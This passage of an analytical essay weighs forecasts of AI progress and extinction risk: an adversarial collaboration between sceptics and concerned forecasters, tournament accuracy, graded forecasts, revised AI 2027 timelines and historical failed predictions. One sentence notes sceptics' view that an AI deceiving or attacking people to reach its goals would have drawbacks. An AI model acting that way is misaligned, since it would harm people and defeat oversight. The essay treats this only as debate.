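Yael and Blake are 22.7 percentage points apart. If the answer is yes, the gap grows to about 30 points, because Yael becomes much more worried while Blake barely changes his mind. If the answer is no, it shrinks to about 19 points. The geometric mean of their odds implies a 22% chance of a yes, so the expected gap is a little under 22 points, about one point less than now. On the project's own score, which measures disagreement logarithmically, the reduction was 5.35%.

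The figure is so small in large part because of arithmetic, so it doesn't prove that evidence can't settle the dispute. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% can think there is at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because otherwise his expected future credence would be higher than his present one. The median sceptic said that a yes from METR would raise his estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but he thought a yes was only 1% likely, so he expected to learn very little.

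The score also covers one question at a time, and events before 2030 may be weak evidence about risk by 2100. Several surprises together could change people's forecasts much more, but the project didn't ask about combinations. It's also unclear whether the participants could predict their own reactions. Concerned participants gave a median forecast of 37% for the risk if two AI disasters with rising death tolls occurred, after about ten minutes of thought. Their median was 17% when they considered a similar question for an hour, perhaps because they had time to think about how governments would respond.

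For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved theirs, while the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate. One sceptic said that if those researchers hadn't convinced him so far, he wasn't sure why a change in their views should change his. Both groups seemed willing to defer to informed people, but mostly to those on their own side.

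### Understanding the other side

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave largely the same ones. Both listed, for example, the arguments that killing everyone would be very hard and that making AI safe was a difficult technical problem. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

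Being able to summarise an argument is a fairly low bar, though, and some participants complained that the other group still misunderstood them. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list of arguments left out the first one, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

The omission matters because the groups differed most over arguments with many steps. The sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and concluded that they were unlikely to all happen. A concerned participant under the alias Teshi pointed out that people on his side instead listed what would have to go right for humanity to survive. If extinction requires five independent events that are each 50% likely, its probability is about 3%, but if survival requires five such events, the probability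 of extinction is about 97%.

The same choice arises with timelines. A sceptic can make it look unlikely that AI will transform the world within ten years by listing everything that must happen first, and a believer can make the opposite look unlikely by listing everything that must happen to stop it. An argument's having many steps is therefore a reason for doubt only if the outcome needs all of them and the steps leading the other way are fewer or more probable.

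Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group was more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics preferred to look at how quickly similar changes had happened in the past. One commenter suggested that this might not reflect a difference in taste, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, and that explanation is bound to be longer than "this has never happened before". Another commenter accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, even when their length is justified. That seems a fair reason for a low prior, but it doesn't settle how much a particular argument should move a reader who has looked for its flaws.

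### Adversarial collaborations in other sciences

Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects also seldom change their minds completely, so people who argue about AI may not be unusually hard to persuade. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted the participants in 18 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics, and heard from 29 people in 13 of them. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

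The survey asked whether either side had shifted, so the 34% isn't quite the share who changed their own minds. Respondents who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the other side had moved towards them. Nobody said that the results favoured the opponent, and five people complained that their opponents hadn't changed enough. One participant said that people just open their minds a little wider.

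The sample was small, and it included nobody who had abandoned a project halfway. People whose theories did well may also have been more willing to reply. Changing one's mind only a little can also be reasonable, since many of the results were mixed. One person who had refereed several collaborations had never seen anybody change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't justified it.

Those scientists at least ran new experiments together. The AI forecasters mostly exchanged arguments that were already public, so one would expect them to change their minds less. Both kinds of project also have trouble finding a decisive test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, explains that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may be peripheral to what the theories are about. Similarly, questions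 about AI that resolve by 2030 may be peripheral to a dispute about 2100.

### Why the sceptics hardly moved

The sceptics' steady forecasts have at least three possible explanations, each with different implications for a reader who can't rebut the case for imminent transformative AI.

The sceptics may have met arguments they couldn't refute and rightly given them little weight. Rosenberg and colleagues warn concerned readers that they will find few specific refutations in the report, and will see sceptics repeating that the long-term future is hard to predict. A sceptic under the alias Gus said he had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be highly sceptical of them. If he is right that such arguments sound about as good when they are false as when they are true, he should hardly update on them, for the reasons Alexander and Fantl give. This account also fits the median sceptic's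 statement that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise his estimate tenfold.

The sceptics may instead have been stubborn. They gave almost no weight to the opinions of AI safety researchers, and it is easy to promise to change one's mind after an event one considers very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues say that motives other than getting the right answer may have affected people's beliefs. But the concerned group also gave the sceptics' arguments little credit, and stubbornness on both sides wouldn't show which side should have changed its mind.

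Finally, the sceptics may have had rebuttals that the other side didn't accept. On timelines they clearly had some, including the need for physical abilities and the slow spread of new technology. They also had specific objections to the case for catastrophe. Some argued, for instance, that deceiving or attacking people would have serious drawbacks for an AI, so it would often have better ways to achieve its goals. The concerned group had answers to many of these objections, but sceptics who found those answers weak would not think they had failed to rebut the argument, so they would have no such failure to update on.

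The forecasts alone can't show which explanation is right. The organisers would have needed to ask each sceptic beforehand how likely he was to find a serious flaw and how far finding one would lower his credence, and then ask afterwards whether he had found one. They could then have used the averaging argument to work out how far each person should have moved.

The small size of the change doesn't settle whether a failed rebuttal should raise one's credence either. If a failed rebuttal had multiplied a sceptic's odds by 5, his estimate would have risen only from 0.1% to about 0.5%, and the two groups would still have been far apart. The sceptics had also spent months on similar questions in the tournament, so they had probably already considered many of the arguments. Like the Harvard audience members who knew the case for extinction well, they had less reason than a newcomer to update on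 hearing it again.

One commenter thought the sceptics' steadiness was strong evidence against the concerned group's case. He reasoned that if an argument can't move clever people with good forecasting records anywhere near its conclusion, it isn't good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments. This is less convincing because the organisers chose superforecasters who had already resisted the argument, and left out any whom it had persuaded to go above 1%. The superforecasters' low median in the tournament is better evidence for his point, since it includes those who were persuaded, and a reader who defers to them should count it once.

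On timelines, the third explanation seems the most likely, because the sceptics gave specific reasons for expecting a long delay between powerful AI and a transformed world. A reader who finds those reasons convincing has a rebuttal. If she doesn't, the fact that the sceptics kept their view doesn't justify keeping hers, though she may still defer to them if she thinks they are better judges than the other side. The two groups' records so far offer little help in choosing between them, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

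## Which forecasters were closer to the truth about AI progress

Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters, who were more sceptical of fast progress, made larger errors on the AI questions, which were the closest to the dispute. None of those questions was about whether AI had transformed the world, though, and a forecaster who is right about the early steps of an argument can still be wrong about the last one.

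### The tournament's resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on four AI results that later occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
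|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio for the view that the experts are the better guides to AI. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that treats the results as independent. All four depended on progress in language models, so a group that underestimated it was likely to miss every time. If the four count as a single surprise, the ratio is about 3, and a reader who had thought the two groups equally good guides should now be about 75% sure that the experts are better. The experts still weren't good guides, since even they gave the Olympiad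 result less than one chance in eleven.

The experts did not have this advantage on other subjects. Overall, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so the AI experts' greater accuracy may partly reflect enthusiasm for their own subject, which happened to advance quickly.

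Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend continues. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. But the second rule is roughly the first step of the four-step argument, and the typical forecaster didn't improve on it by adding personal judgement.

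The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy correlated with their views about long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. A reader therefore can't settle the dispute about extinction by siding with the most accurate forecasters, at least when accuracy was measured mostly on questions about other things.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% probability and the experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour. If he hasn't, it will be only 99/91, or about 1.1, in the superforecasters' favour. Forecasters who give very low probabilities gain little each time they are right and lose a lot when they are wrong, so an absence of dramatic AI progress by 2030 would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters'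 view.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, with similar results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best. By the second year machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

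The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

His own forecasts were also too slow, even though he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That August he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. He did better on METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete 80%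 of the time. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. His forecast of six hours seems about right.

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on a logarithmic scale a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect 10% to become only 12%. A sceptic can correct both mistakes without accepting any claim about superintelligence.

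Forecasters were furthest off about mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. Experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted something similar in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, called the prediction "pure fantasy".

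The average expert was nearly thirty years out on this question, which is a problem for anyone who defers to the average expert. But that doesn't mean every expert forecast should be moved earlier. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed researchers' predictions from six years earlier about 32 AI milestones and judged them "just right". Experts' errors have changed over time, so a correction that fits the last 18 months may not fit the next 18.

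Todd's choice of forecasts is also open to question, because he believes in fairly short timelines, and someone with that view will find it easier to admit underestimating progress than overestimating it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) looks instead at the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had resolved by September 2026, only one was correct. The incorrect ones included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The correct one was the Olympiad gold medal, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

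The two scorings conflict less than they seem to. Todd says that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. A prediction that comes true a year late is wrong if forecasts are scored by their deadlines, but it was close to the truth for someone asking about the next ten years. If longer forecasts also took up to three times as long as predicted, something expected in two years would arrive within six.

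### How AI 2027's authors changed their dates

Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 when he and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. By the end of that year he expected an "automated coder" in late 2029. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he then moved the date to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount.

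New models had continued the faster trend in METR's data, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one. He based this second change more on his impression of Claude Opus 4.6 than on measurements.

In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would likely arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

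People who respond to evidence should sometimes move their dates earlier and sometimes later, so these changes don't show that the forecasters are guessing, as critics might think. By the averaging argument, a steady drift one way would have been a worse sign. The size of the changes is more of a problem, because the dates moved by more than a year twice in under two years. A reader therefore shouldn't rely much on the difference between 2027 and 2029.

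Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, have also graded its predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable ones at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. In July they raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, far more than the $38 billion the scenario had predicted for the largest AI company.

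At 65% of the scenario's pace, its jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which would push those dates back by about a year. This error is large for someone planning the next two years, though it matters little to a claim about the next ten.

One reason to discount these grades is that the forecasters marked their own work, and they admit that some of the items were already true when they published. Another is that the early part of such a scenario is its least dramatic part. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, by a different grader, assesses *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. "On track" means only that nothing has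 gone wrong yet, so a forecast that AI will transform the world in 2027 could keep that rating until shortly before it fails.

Forecasters at FutureSearch, a rival group, studied the AI 2027 models before publication, adapted them, and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The scenario felt far-fetched to them. A year later they wrote that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Unlike a reader who can't find a flaw in the argument, they had specific objections, which may still prove right about the date. But their sense that the scenario was far-fetched was a poor guide.

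### Sixty years of failed predictions

There is, however, a much longer record of people who were sure that human-level AI was close. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) starts with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, who said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took 39 years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". The same year, the mathematician I. J. Good thought that an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably exist before 2000. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010.

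These forecasters knew as much about AI as anyone at the time. A layperson who tried to rebut Minsky in 1970 would very likely have failed, but deferring to him would have left them badly wrong about AI progress.

The archive can't show what share of predictions fail, because it accepts only predictions that failed or are still open. Its first six entries, which include an earlier prediction by Minsky, all failed. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success next time as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), which gives 1/8, or 12.5%. That estimate is unreliable because of how the archive selects its entries, and because the six predictions came from only five people, who knew one another's work. A similar collection of failed predictions by sceptics would include the forecast that AI would solve the mathematicians' problem in 2054.

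Whenever human-level AI arrives, everyone who predicted an earlier date will have been wrong, so the list of failed predictions would look the same in 2031 whether it were coming in 2032 or 2132. These failures are good evidence that eminent people make confident predictions about AI whether or not it is near, so one more such prediction should hardly change anyone's credence. But they are much weaker evidence that human-level AI isn't near now.

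Forecasts from the last five years are clearly the better guide to next year's benchmark scores or revenue, because they are about the same quantities and the same kind of AI. But recent forecasts about whether AI will transform the world by some date haven't resolved, so nearly all the ones we can check are old. Today's forecasters have better evidence than Simon and Minsky did. Simon and Minsky had no measured trend in what machines could do across hundreds of tasks, and nobody was paying $100 billion a year for their programs.

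Moravec's case is harder to set aside. He extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power, and that growth largely continued, but he went wrong in inferring humanlike ability from it. The four-step argument also has to move from an observable trend to a conclusion that nobody can check yet.

A reader can use both records by weighting them. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the present case resembles the old ones and that recent forecasts are the better guide. If the first view would make transformative AI within ten years 5% likely and the second would make it 40% likely, her credence is 22.5%. If the surprises since 2022 were three times as likely on the second view as on the first, she should raise the second view's weight to 75%, which brings her credence to about 31%.

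### Which steps the record supports

The evidence up to December 2026 most strongly supports the first step of the argument, that measured abilities rise on a trend. People who expected the trend to stall were wrong, and so were many who expected it to continue at its older, slower rate. Revenue is some evidence against the objection that benchmarks measure nothing of practical use. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion by July, though that is still less than a thousandth of world output.

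The results in mathematics matter more than the benchmarks for the second step, that AI will soon do the work of AI researchers. Todd and Tsvi had both expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and Tsvi doubted that language models would get better at truly new problems. AI's solutions to hundreds of open problems are strong evidence against Tsvi's doubt. They are weaker evidence against Toby Ord's view, because people had already posed those problems.

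One serious measurement now supports the third step, that AI speeds up AI research, and it surprised even the people who most expected a speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Under the most aggressive version of their own model, less than three months old, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4%. Either the model was wrong or the measurement is too high. If such a measurement is five times as likely when the speed-up is real as when it isn't, someone who fully trusted the 4% should have raised their estimate only to about 17%. Lifland and colleagues mostly looked for faults in the model, which is reasonable given how new it was, but the possibility that the measurement is too high also deserves some weight.

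METR's estimate of how fast models are improving is lower when it includes models from companies other than Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or its earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

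Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses another METR conclusion, that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is a failed search for a flaw. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, so they could search much better than most readers could. But a bottleneck that appears only when AI does nearly all of the research would have been hard to find in October 2026.

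Forecasts about the last step, from automated research to a transformed world, have almost no track record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody can measure how well calibrated forecasters are about AGI itself. AI has had no large effect on output or employment so far, but most forecasters on both sides, including Todd, expected this, so it is only weak evidence for the sceptics, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

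If people were too cautious about the first three steps, that is some reason to think they are too cautious about the fourth, because the same expectation of gradual change lies behind all their forecasts. But the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration mostly doubted this last step, for reasons such as cost and slow adoption, which benchmarks don't measure. The tournament's forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress in software but overestimated it for hydrogen plants and carbon capture. This suggests that forecasts of a transformation as large as the industrial revolution may be too fast, since it would need a lot of building. Two technologies are a small sample, but they are evidence about physical building, which AI benchmarks leave out.

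A reader who gave the four steps probabilities of 70%, 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, would put the chance that all four hold at 7%. If the record since 2022 raises her first three probabilities to 95%, 70% and 70% and the last stays at 40%, the total rises to about 19%. Certainty about the first three would raise it only to 40%, so she can now learn much more from evidence about factories, wages and output than from another benchmark.
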